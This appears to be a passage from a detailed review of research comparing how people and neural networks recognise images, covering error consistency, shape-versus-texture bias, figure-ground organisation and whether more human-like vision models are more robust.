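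A single κ is very imprecise. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. It was wider when the observers were right nearly every time, because κ then depends on only a few errors. Small samples can also make κ too low, since an observer may happen to make no mistakes in them, which makes κ zero.

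The 2021 averages are more stable because they combine many conditions and several people. Klein and colleagues confirmed the main conclusion that people are more consistent with one another than any of the 52 models is with people. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the order of SWSL (0.237) and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (0.240) in the table above doesn't show which is more consistent with people.

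The ranking as a whole was fairly stable, however. On average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order in the bootstrapped rankings. This follows from the average Kendall's τ of 0.88, since τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. (The paper gives the share as 88%, which is τ itself.) On Brain-Score, which includes the same test, CLIP also came first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

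Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracies around 75% and never above 90%. They also note that several well-known comparisons, including the one on LAION-C, gave no confidence intervals.

### Giving the model a blurrier view

Some of the difference in errors may come from the test conditions. In 2023, Priyank Jaini and colleagues used Imagen, an image generator, as a classifier, and it reached the highest error consistency with people at the time. This suggested that learning to generate images makes a network's vision more like that of people. Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler possible explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

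They tested this on a large open version of CLIP by shrinking or blurring its input images, without retraining it. They compared its answers with those of people who had seen the sharp originals.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP, original images | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 75% | 0.35 |
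| CLIP, blurred images | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people. It also lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level, which by itself makes a higher κ possible. But equal accuracy can't fully explain the change, because Imagen and the smaller CLIP tested in 2021 were about as accurate as people and had κ values of only 0.31 and 0.28.

A better explanation is that people can't take in all the detail of a picture in 200 milliseconds. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and people are less sensitive to fine patterns in a brief flash than in a long look. Wolff and colleagues chose the strength of the blur by testing several strengths on the benchmark itself, which could have inflated the result. However, a filter based on 1979 measurements of human vision did almost as well, at 0.365. Firestone recommended this sort of adjustment when he proposed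 putting human limits on machines. It makes the comparison fairer, but a classifier in ordinary use still gets the sharp image and makes mistakes that are less like people's.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the best score any classifier could get on this benchmark is 0.674, well above the 0.43 between people. A classifier could score higher because two people each make their own random mistakes, while it could follow the majority on every image. But a classifier with a score of 0.674 would be right on only 67% of the images, and the best possible score falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

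Past a certain point, a model can't become more accurate without its errors becoming less human-like by this measure. A model that is right on 95% of the images can't score above 0.27 when compared with a person who is right on 75%. This trade-off may partly explain why Athreya and Malladi found that most of the models that beat people on silhouettes also made less human-like errors.

### Grading images by how hard people find them

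Averaging over all strengths of a distortion mixes pictures that nearly everyone recognises with pictures that nobody does. The strength settings also aren't comparable across distortions, since they don't show how much blur is as bad as a given amount of noise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) puts all the distortions on one scale, based on how much they lower people's accuracy.

The study first converts each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. It then calculates Glass's delta:

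Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. For those images, the mean logit was 2.14, or an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. A distortion that lowers people to 50% has a logit of 0, so its Δ is −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6.

The study used a statistical fit to sort the conditions into four regimes. In the "reference" regime, people do about as well as on undistorted images. Their accuracy is moderately lower in the "near" regime, much lower in the "far" regime, and at chance in the "extreme" regime. The study excludes the extreme regime from its comparison of models because people's errors there have almost no pattern to match.

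The study compares 31 models with people on two measures, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is based only on the images that both observers got wrong, and measures whether they chose the same wrong label. The two measures can differ a lot. At very low contrast, for example, people tend to fail on the same images but rarely make the same wrong guess. The study averages the two measures and divides the result by the corresponding figure for pairs of people.

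Image-text models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like. On moderately distorted images, they and the convolutional networks scored higher than vision transformers. On heavily distorted images, image-text models and vision transformers scored about the same, and convolutional networks scored lower. For strong blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Some models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement in the near regime, but none did overall.

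A ranking from a single level of distortion would therefore have been misleading. The reasons for the differences are less clear, because the image-text models differed in both training data and design, and the study counts EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the vision transformers. Grading the images by human difficulty also doesn't match the models' accuracy to people's. Vision transformers were often very accurate on the milder distortions, which alone lowers the error consistency they can reach. Only four people saw each condition, so small differences between models are no more reliable here than in the 2021 ranking.

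### Making two models disagree

All of these studies use a fixed set of images. If two models give the same answers on that set, the results can't show which model is closer to people, and networks trained on the same photographs often make the same mistakes. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) proposed making new images, the controversial stimuli mentioned earlier, to tell such models apart. The search starts from noise and adjusts the image until the two models confidently disagree, for instance when one classifies it as a 3 and the other as a 7. A person's answer can then match at most one of the models.

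An adversarial example counts as an error only if altering the image hasn't changed its correct label, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that the label can change. Controversial stimuli, which are images that models classify differently, avoid this problem because the search for them doesn't require a correct label. People label the images afterwards.

Golan and colleagues tested models that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. When they compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, people's judgements tended to agree more with the adversarially trained network. When both networks had adversarial training, the images were often unrecognisable. Such images reveal a fault in the models, but they provide little evidence about where people and models place the boundary between two categories, because people don't see either category in them.

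Reznik and colleagues addressed this with an image generator, which keeps the pictures object-like. Of their four adversarially trained networks, two were convolutional and two were transformers. Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, so these were promising candidates for human-like categories. For each pair of networks, the search looked for an image x that minimises

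−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

Here f₁(A | x) is the first network's probability for category A, and f₂(B | x) is the second network's probability for category B. The total is close to zero only if both probabilities are close to 1, so that the two networks assign x to different categories with high confidence.

The study used eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship, so there were 56 ways to assign a different category to each network in a pair. The team kept three images per assignment for each of the six pairs of networks, for a total of 1,008. Ten people chose between the two labels for each image, with no time limit.

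Each network agreed with people about half of the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the images that targeted it, whereas the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks had to average 50%, because each image targeted two networks and every answer agreed with exactly one of them. Four networks with almost perfectly human categories would also have averaged 50%.

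The networks shared the answers fairly evenly. The most uneven split was 57.9 to 42.1, and no pair differed significantly from an even split. A network that categorised the way people do would have beaten each rival by about 86 to 14.

No network clearly matched people best, even when the pictures were unambiguous. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time, while other participants predicted those answers about 93% of the time.

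Reznik and colleagues also used a score that gives more weight to answers that the person and the network were more confident about. It runs from −1 to 1, and the design doesn't force its average to zero, because the two networks can differ in confidence. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly but significantly above zero, while the transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. All four scores were far below those that people achieved when predicting one another.

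The 17 networks that were not used to make the images give a better idea of how far such networks are from people, because making the images did not determine their scores. Their agreement with individual people averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached 73.2%, 8 points below the average pair of people.

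The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. In the 2020 study, networks were far more consistent with one another than with people. The two studies measure agreement differently, but the choice of images probably explains more of the contrast, because Reznik and colleagues selected theirs to make networks of this kind disagree. For the same reason, the 14-point difference would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

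## Shape, texture and the cues that decide a label

Error consistency doesn't show which features lead people and networks to make different mistakes. Of these features, researchers have studied texture the most. In their experiments, shape means an object's contours, and texture means a pattern that looks much the same wherever you sample it, such as fur, brickwork or a shelf packed with bottles.

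A common explanation for why networks classify by texture is shortcut learning, or relying on patterns that predict the label only in pictures like the training photographs. If nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass, a network can label the cows correctly by detecting grass. The problem won't show up in test photographs from the same source, but it will in a photograph of a cow on a beach.

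Texture can only be a shortcut on ImageNet if it is enough to tell most of the classes apart, and apparently it is. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the image and not how distant patches are arranged. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report that a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 managed 92.9%. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.)

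### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but this may just have been because ImageNet contains few such pictures. The team therefore used cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which look more like photographs.

The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, spread evenly over the 16 categories of the usual task. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. They then combined objects with textures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network resemble those of the object picture, while its Gram matrices, which ignore where features occur, resemble those of the texture picture. They made five images for each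 of the 256 pairings of categories, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image briefly (the paper gives both 200 and 300 milliseconds) and clicked on the category they saw. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The result is a ratio:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

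Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape or the texture category. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape category on 11.7% of the images and the texture category on 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, which leaves out the other 40% of its answers.

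| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the texture, and their answers hardly differed from those of the earlier participants. They told ten more to ignore the shape, but these people still chose the shape much of the time.

If ImageNet's textures cause the networks' preference for texture, training on repainted pictures should remove it. The team made Stylized ImageNet by repainting ImageNet pictures in styles taken from a collection of 79,434 paintings. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% accuracy on the repainted pictures, so small patches were no longer enough to identify most of them. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%.

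The retrained network also had the correct class in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the standard network did so for 16.4% of repainted ones. This difference does not establish that shape carries over better than texture, because the team started the retraining from a network already trained on ImageNet, so ordinary photographs were not new to it. The shape bias is the more convincing result, since it shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to follow either cue. The bias did not make the network's metamers any easier for people to recognise.

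### What makes a network follow texture

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in more ordinary parts of training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture in ambiguous images, including large letters made of small copies of another letter. On the letters, both networks learned the shape at least as accurately as the texture, so convolution itself doesn't seem to prevent networks from learning shape.

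Part of the cause was cropping. Standard training shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. Such a piece may be all fur and no outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Simple alterations to the training photographs raised it further, and the effects added up:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
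|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Other possible causes had less effect on shape bias. A self-supervised ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0%, but one trained with labels and the same image alterations reached 40.4%, so the labels did not explain the low shape bias. CORnet-S, which is modelled on the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3%.

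Networks that classify images by texture still contain much information about shape. A simple classifier that used the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. It was less accurate on shape when it used later layers, so AlexNet loses some of the shape information before it produces a label.

The effect of larger training sets is less clear. Several studies found a higher shape bias in models trained on more data. But in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images had a shape bias of 21%, the same as the standard version.

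Training on images paired with text seems to help, but not enough to match people. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenCLIP models, open counterparts of CLIP trained on about two billion web images. On the cue-conflict images, only one had a shape bias significantly different from 50%, compared with 96% for people, though they attribute the gap to the images rather than the models.

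### What is wrong with the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of the experiment:

- The texture pictures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and pieces of outline. The "bottle" texture is a photograph of many bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle.
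- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A control experiment in the original study supports the point about the background. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the rest white. People still favoured shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. But a filled silhouette also loses the contours inside the object, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. The study has no control for the icons, which people used in every condition.

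Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in a sample of images, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The human figure of 96% may therefore be partly due to people being able to make out only the shape. This would also explain why people who tried to ignore the shape kept choosing it.

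Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed individual cues instead of putting them in conflict. They weakened one cue, left the others as intact as possible, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey.

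Twenty people saw 800 images for 200 milliseconds each, with every image shown in only one version. They answered by clicking on written category names instead of icons, and could also choose "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
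| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training removed much of this weakness without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

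The conclusion about local shape is plausible, but the two manipulations were not equally strong. By the team's measurements, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. This imbalance must explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

The result counts against the idea that ResNet-50 works like a BagNet. The shuffled pieces were about 37 pixels wide, and a BagNet with 33-pixel patches has a top-five accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet. A network that only collected evidence from patches of that size should have classified the shuffled images much more accurately than ResNet-50 did, unless the false edges caused most of the drop in accuracy.

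Even so, the texture column shows a clear difference from people: with texture reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The scoring exaggerates the gap a little, because a network's answer counted only if its score was above 0.5. When the highest-scoring answer counted regardless of that threshold, ResNet-50 kept 84%. On the other hand, a ResNet-50 had labelled most of the test images with great confidence. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62% with texture reduced and 24% with local shape disrupted. The network therefore depends on texture less than on local shape, but more than people do.

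The titles of the 2018 and 2025 papers contradict each other, but their experiments measure different things. Cue-conflict tests measure which cue determines the label when two disagree, while suppression tests measure how much a network depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. If a network can recognise a zebra equally well from its stripes or its outline, removing the stripes would not reduce its accuracy, yet it might still label a striped horse a zebra. On both tests, the ordinary ResNet-50 gives texture more weight than people do.

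Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict images, with pictures that contain only shape or only texture. They score a network by the rank r of the correct label among all its classes:

sensitivity = average of 1/r

A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Dividing the texture score by the sum of the shape and texture scores gives a texture preference, which was 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the shape pictures and texture pictures come from different categories, which the team selected because people and networks could recognise them. A value of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 did about equally well on the two sets, and we can't infer from it which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted.

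The balance between cues also depends on the kind of images a network is meant to classify. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more performance when texture was removed than those trained on everyday photographs, and medical networks lost more when colour was removed. A field of wheat has no characteristic outline, so using texture to recognise it is hardly a shortcut.

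### Whether shape bias makes a network robust

Geirhos and colleagues expected shape to be a more robust cue than texture, because noise, rain and snow can distort an object's texture while leaving its outline visible. Their network trained on Stylized ImageNet did better than the ordinary one on every distortion in their laboratory set except blur. Training on both photographs and stylized images lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3.

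However, the network trained only on repainted pictures, which had a shape bias of 81%, had a corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It was better on noise and worse on most kinds of blur. It also started from much lower accuracy on clean photographs (60.2% against 76.1%), so this is another case in which a smaller gap doesn't mean better labels.

Repainting photographs makes texture useless and also gives the network far more varied pictures. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects by training small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, some of them with edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. The ordinary network classified 63 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, compared with 144 for a network trained on repainted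 photographs and 155 for one trained on edge maps. But training on edge maps did not consistently protect networks against corruptions.

Blending the photograph with a repainted edge map gave the best protection, and it also brought the texture back and greatly reduced the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product. This explanation fits DeepAugment's success on renditions, since its distortions are also varied.

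Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, renditions and repainted pictures, but not significantly with robustness to corruptions or adversarial attacks. The adversarially trained networks did best on sketches and against attacks when their shape bias was around 50%, and worse when it was higher or lower.

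Even on sketches, the gains in accuracy may not come from shape bias. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, colour distortion alone raised accuracy on sketches by 5.7 points and shape bias by 6. The remaining steps raised shape bias by another 36 points but accuracy on sketches by only 2.4.

Whether shape bias rises or falls with ordinary accuracy depends on which models one compares. Across 16 architectures trained in the same way, Hermann and colleagues found that the more accurate models had a higher shape bias, whereas among the 48 ResNet-50s the more accurate models had a lower one. Kim and colleagues argue that their own scores settle the matter, because sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both rise with accuracy. But a better classifier will tend to rank the correct label higher on any picture it can recognise, so this result is less informative than it seems.

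Shape bias is therefore a poor guide to robustness in general. It helps somewhat to predict how well a network will do on pictures that lack the usual textures, but a developer who cares about those pictures could test the network on them directly.

### Telling an object from its background

Vision also involves working out which parts of a picture belong to an object, a process psychologists call figure-ground organisation. People can use shape to do this even for objects they have never seen before. They tend to see a region as the object if it bulges outwards or another region surrounds it.

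*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 vision transformers contain the same kind of information. For each model, the researchers used ordinary photographs to train a linear probe, which classifies a small patch of the image as object or background from a weighted sum of the patch's activations. They then applied the probes, without further training, to copies of the photographs in which random textures or colours filled the object and the background.

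BEiT-3-L, a large model trained on images and text, correctly classified 98.1% of the photographs and 98.6% of the retextured copies. Models trained mainly to name objects usually lost more accuracy, and the weakest, FlexiViT-B, fell from 95.8% to 85.8%.

The retextured copies are an easy test, though. A rule that picked out the object by the area of the regions, given their exact boundaries, scored 94.4%, more than nine of the 25 models. Better evidence comes from artificial images of random shapes, whose sizes and positions the researchers chose to defeat such rules:

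| Cue to the object | Best model | Weakest model | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by the other region | 98.6% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Bulges outwards | 73.0% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Parallel sides | 65.2% | 49.8% | 62.7% |
| Symmetrical | 56.7% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

Every model did better than the simple rules when one region surrounded the other. Most models also tended to pick the bulging region, though less strongly, and they showed little sign of using symmetry. The networks had never seen these random shapes, so they could not have relied on recognising a familiar object or its texture.

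The probes worked best on the middle layers, and AlexNet also contained more information about shape than its labels reflected. A successful probe doesn't mean that a model uses the information when it names an object. The study didn't test people on the same images, so it doesn't show how closely the models match them.

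## Whether more human-like models are more robust

Training networks to rely on shape makes them more like people in one respect, but it does little for robustness in general. A broader hypothesis is that a network would be more robust to unfamiliar images if it represented all images more like people do. The converse claim, that making a network more robust makes it more human-like, has some support from adversarial training, which makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise.

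Either claim, if true, would produce a correlation between how human-like a model is and how robust it is, but so would a third factor that improves both, such as better training data. The most useful experiments therefore make a network more human-like on purpose and then measure its robustness.

### Training on similarity judgements

A network can tell lizards from lemons without grouping lizards with other animals. In one ordinary vision transformer, the activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this with a method called AligNet. It uses odd-one-out judgements, in which people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. The method has three steps:

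1. Adjust a large image-text network, the "teacher", until its odd-one-out choices resemble people's on pictures of 1,854 objects. If x is the teacher's list of activations for a picture, the adjusted list is Wx + b, and only W and b change.
2. Sort ImageNet's training photographs into clusters using the adjusted activations. Draw sets of three, two from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's judgement of each set.
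3. Fine-tune other networks to reproduce these judgements, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the starting values.

The similarity of pictures i and j is x_i · x_j, the sum of the products of their activations. Apart from a scaling factor, softmax turns the three similarities in a set into the probability that each pair is the closest. Similarities of 2, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 79%, 11% and 11%. The networks learn these probabilities and not just the closest pair, so they learn which choices are nearly tied.

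The team collected new judgements from 473 people to test the result. On sets of pictures from three different categories, the original networks chose the same picture as most people 35% to 57% of the time (guessing would give 33%). After AligNet, this rose to between 66% and 69%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

To measure robustness, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's activations before and after AligNet. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on ImageNet-C and 1.4 on ImageNet-R. It also rose for every network on BREEDS, a group of tests whose training and test images come from different subtypes of a category. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to label poodles.

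The gains were smallest where the original network was already strong. SigLIP, an image-text network similar to CLIP, got slightly worse on corruptions and renditions. Its successor, SigLIP 2, barely changed or got worse on the unfamiliar test sets.

Some of the improvement may come from the teacher rather than the human judgements, because the teacher had learned from a huge web collection and some of the other networks had seen only ImageNet. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been adjusted to human judgements. The human judgements still gave a small but significant advantage when networks had to learn new categories from one example each. That control measured learning from few examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on ImageNet-A came from the human judgements. The teacher's own improvement on BREEDS is better evidence that they helped,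 because it was trained on its own adjusted judgements and the human data were the main thing those could add.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe AligNet as comparable to adversarial training for robustness, which is harder to accept. They took the figures for adversarial training and for the ordinary network from another group's survey. In that comparison, the ordinary network scores 34.3 on ImageNet-C and the AligNet version scores 72.3, a difference of 38 points. Their own before-and-after tests show an average gain of 1.8 points, so the two groups must have measured something differently.

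### Matching the regions people use

People and networks can also differ in which parts of a picture they rely on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared people with networks using ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers parts of a picture until a network can name the object. The game produced maps of the important regions for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Players tended to uncover animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

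For networks, the team used the gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the score. They calculated the rank correlation between the human and network maps and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players. The best of 84 networks scored 38%. Half of the networks did no better than the average human map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture regardless of its content.

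Harmonisation adds the mismatch between the maps to the usual training loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's map, φ is the human map, and P_i shrinks a map to the i-th of several resolutions. The function z rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values, which mark the important regions. The last term penalizes large weights θ.

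Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's score for matching people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. The higher score is unsurprising, since harmonisation trains the network to match people, but the network also became more human-like on a task it hadn't trained for. In that task, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with only some of the important pixels visible. As more pixels were shown, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's.

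To test robustness, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched in *Adversarial Alignment* for the smallest change to each of 1,000 pictures that would alter a network's label. The average change was 14.69 for a harmonised ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, though the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Successful attacks on harmonised networks concentrated on the regions people use to recognise objects, such as a monkey's face, where people would be more likely to notice them.

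This test was fairly weak, because the search took only three steps and followed the network's gradients, which harmonisation is designed to change. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better check on whether the network is really harder to fool.

The same study gives evidence against the hypothesis. Across 283 networks, more accurate ones tolerated larger changes (correlation 0.70), but the attacks that fooled them matched the regions people use less closely (−0.53). The most accurate network, a version of EVA, was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained ResNets, but its attacks correlated at −0.15 with the human maps.

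### Training with blur

Much of what people see is blurred because the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, but most training photographs are sharp. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional architectures on only sharp photographs, on mostly sharp ones with some mild blur, or on an equal mix of sharp photographs and four strengths of blur.

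The networks with the strongest blur training predicted activity in people's early visual areas better than the standard networks did. They also predicted the responses of neurons in the first two visual areas of macaques (V1 and V2) better, but were no better for V4 or the inferior temporal cortex. Their shape bias rose considerably but stayed below people's.

Blur training also made the networks more robust to most of the 19 kinds of degradation in the full version of ImageNet-C. Some of these are blurs, on which improvement is expected, but the networks also handled noise better. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on one distortion had helped little with others. Blur training may be an exception because blur removes the fine detail that noise disrupts.

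This doesn't show that likeness to the brain made the networks robust. Blur training uses no human data, and it could have improved the brain predictions and the robustness separately. The gain in shape bias also may not mean that the networks got better at using shape, because shape bias can rise when a network merely gets worse at using texture. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images made networks' tolerance of blur more human-like, but improved their recognition of global shape only slightly or not at all.

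### Whether robust networks become more human-like

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found evidence for the converse, that more robust models are more human-like. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (an ANN is an artificial neural network), they used ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s to design changes to photographs. They then showed people each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

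Image changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same size designed with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. The changes could also target a particular category, such as turning a dog into a crab, and people chose the intended one about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the errors.

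The changes were small compared with the distance between two natural photographs, but they were visible. The largest had a length of 30, ten times the limit used in the network's training. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, or 20 steps of brightness. The changes had to be about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in a second network of the same type.

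Adversarial training thus makes a network sensitive to some of the same changes as people. The two may still divide images into different categories, because a partial match is enough for such changes to affect both, as Reznik and colleagues point out. Their own robust networks disagreed with people on many images.

Another human trait that adversarial training produces is "perceptual straightness". As a natural video plays, the pixel values follow a very crooked path from frame to frame, but earlier experiments suggest that the path is straighter in human perception. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, looked for the same effect in artificial networks. If x_t is the list of activations for frame t, the step between frames is v_t = x_t − x_(t−1), and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

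c_t = arccos( v_t · v_(t+1) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t+1)‖) )

Three frames at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight path with a curvature of 0 degrees. Moving the third to (1, 1) makes the curvature 90 degrees.

Ordinary classifiers made the path more crooked than it was in the pixels, while most adversarially trained ones made it straighter. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave steadier scores from frame to frame. But networks built to withstand corruptions or small shifts of the image did not straighten the path, so straightening seems to go with adversarial robustness rather than robustness in general.

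Harrington and colleagues suggest that the training matters here rather than the resulting robustness, because a network with a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex was reportedly robust to attacks but did not have straight paths in its later layers. That example is doubtful because Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of networks with this kind of front end. They had to leave out all seven such networks because AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, would not run on them.

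### Comparing many networks

Hoak and colleagues tested the general relationship on 118 other networks. They compared each network's scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks with its accuracy under AutoAttack. The attacks could change each value in an image by up to a quarter, a half or one full step of brightness. Average scores for predicting brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average scores for matching human behaviour explained 7% for the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with robustness to the two stronger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness to those attacks.

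A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Some measure how well a network predicts the responses of V1 and V2 to textures, and others measure how often it classifies cue-conflict images by shape. Hoak and colleagues conclude that a preference for texture over shape is associated with robustness, but this misreads the cue-conflict scores, which are higher for networks that favor shape. The correlation may also reflect a difference between groups of networks, as it did for metamers, because Gavrikov and Keuper found no such correlation among networks without adversarial training.

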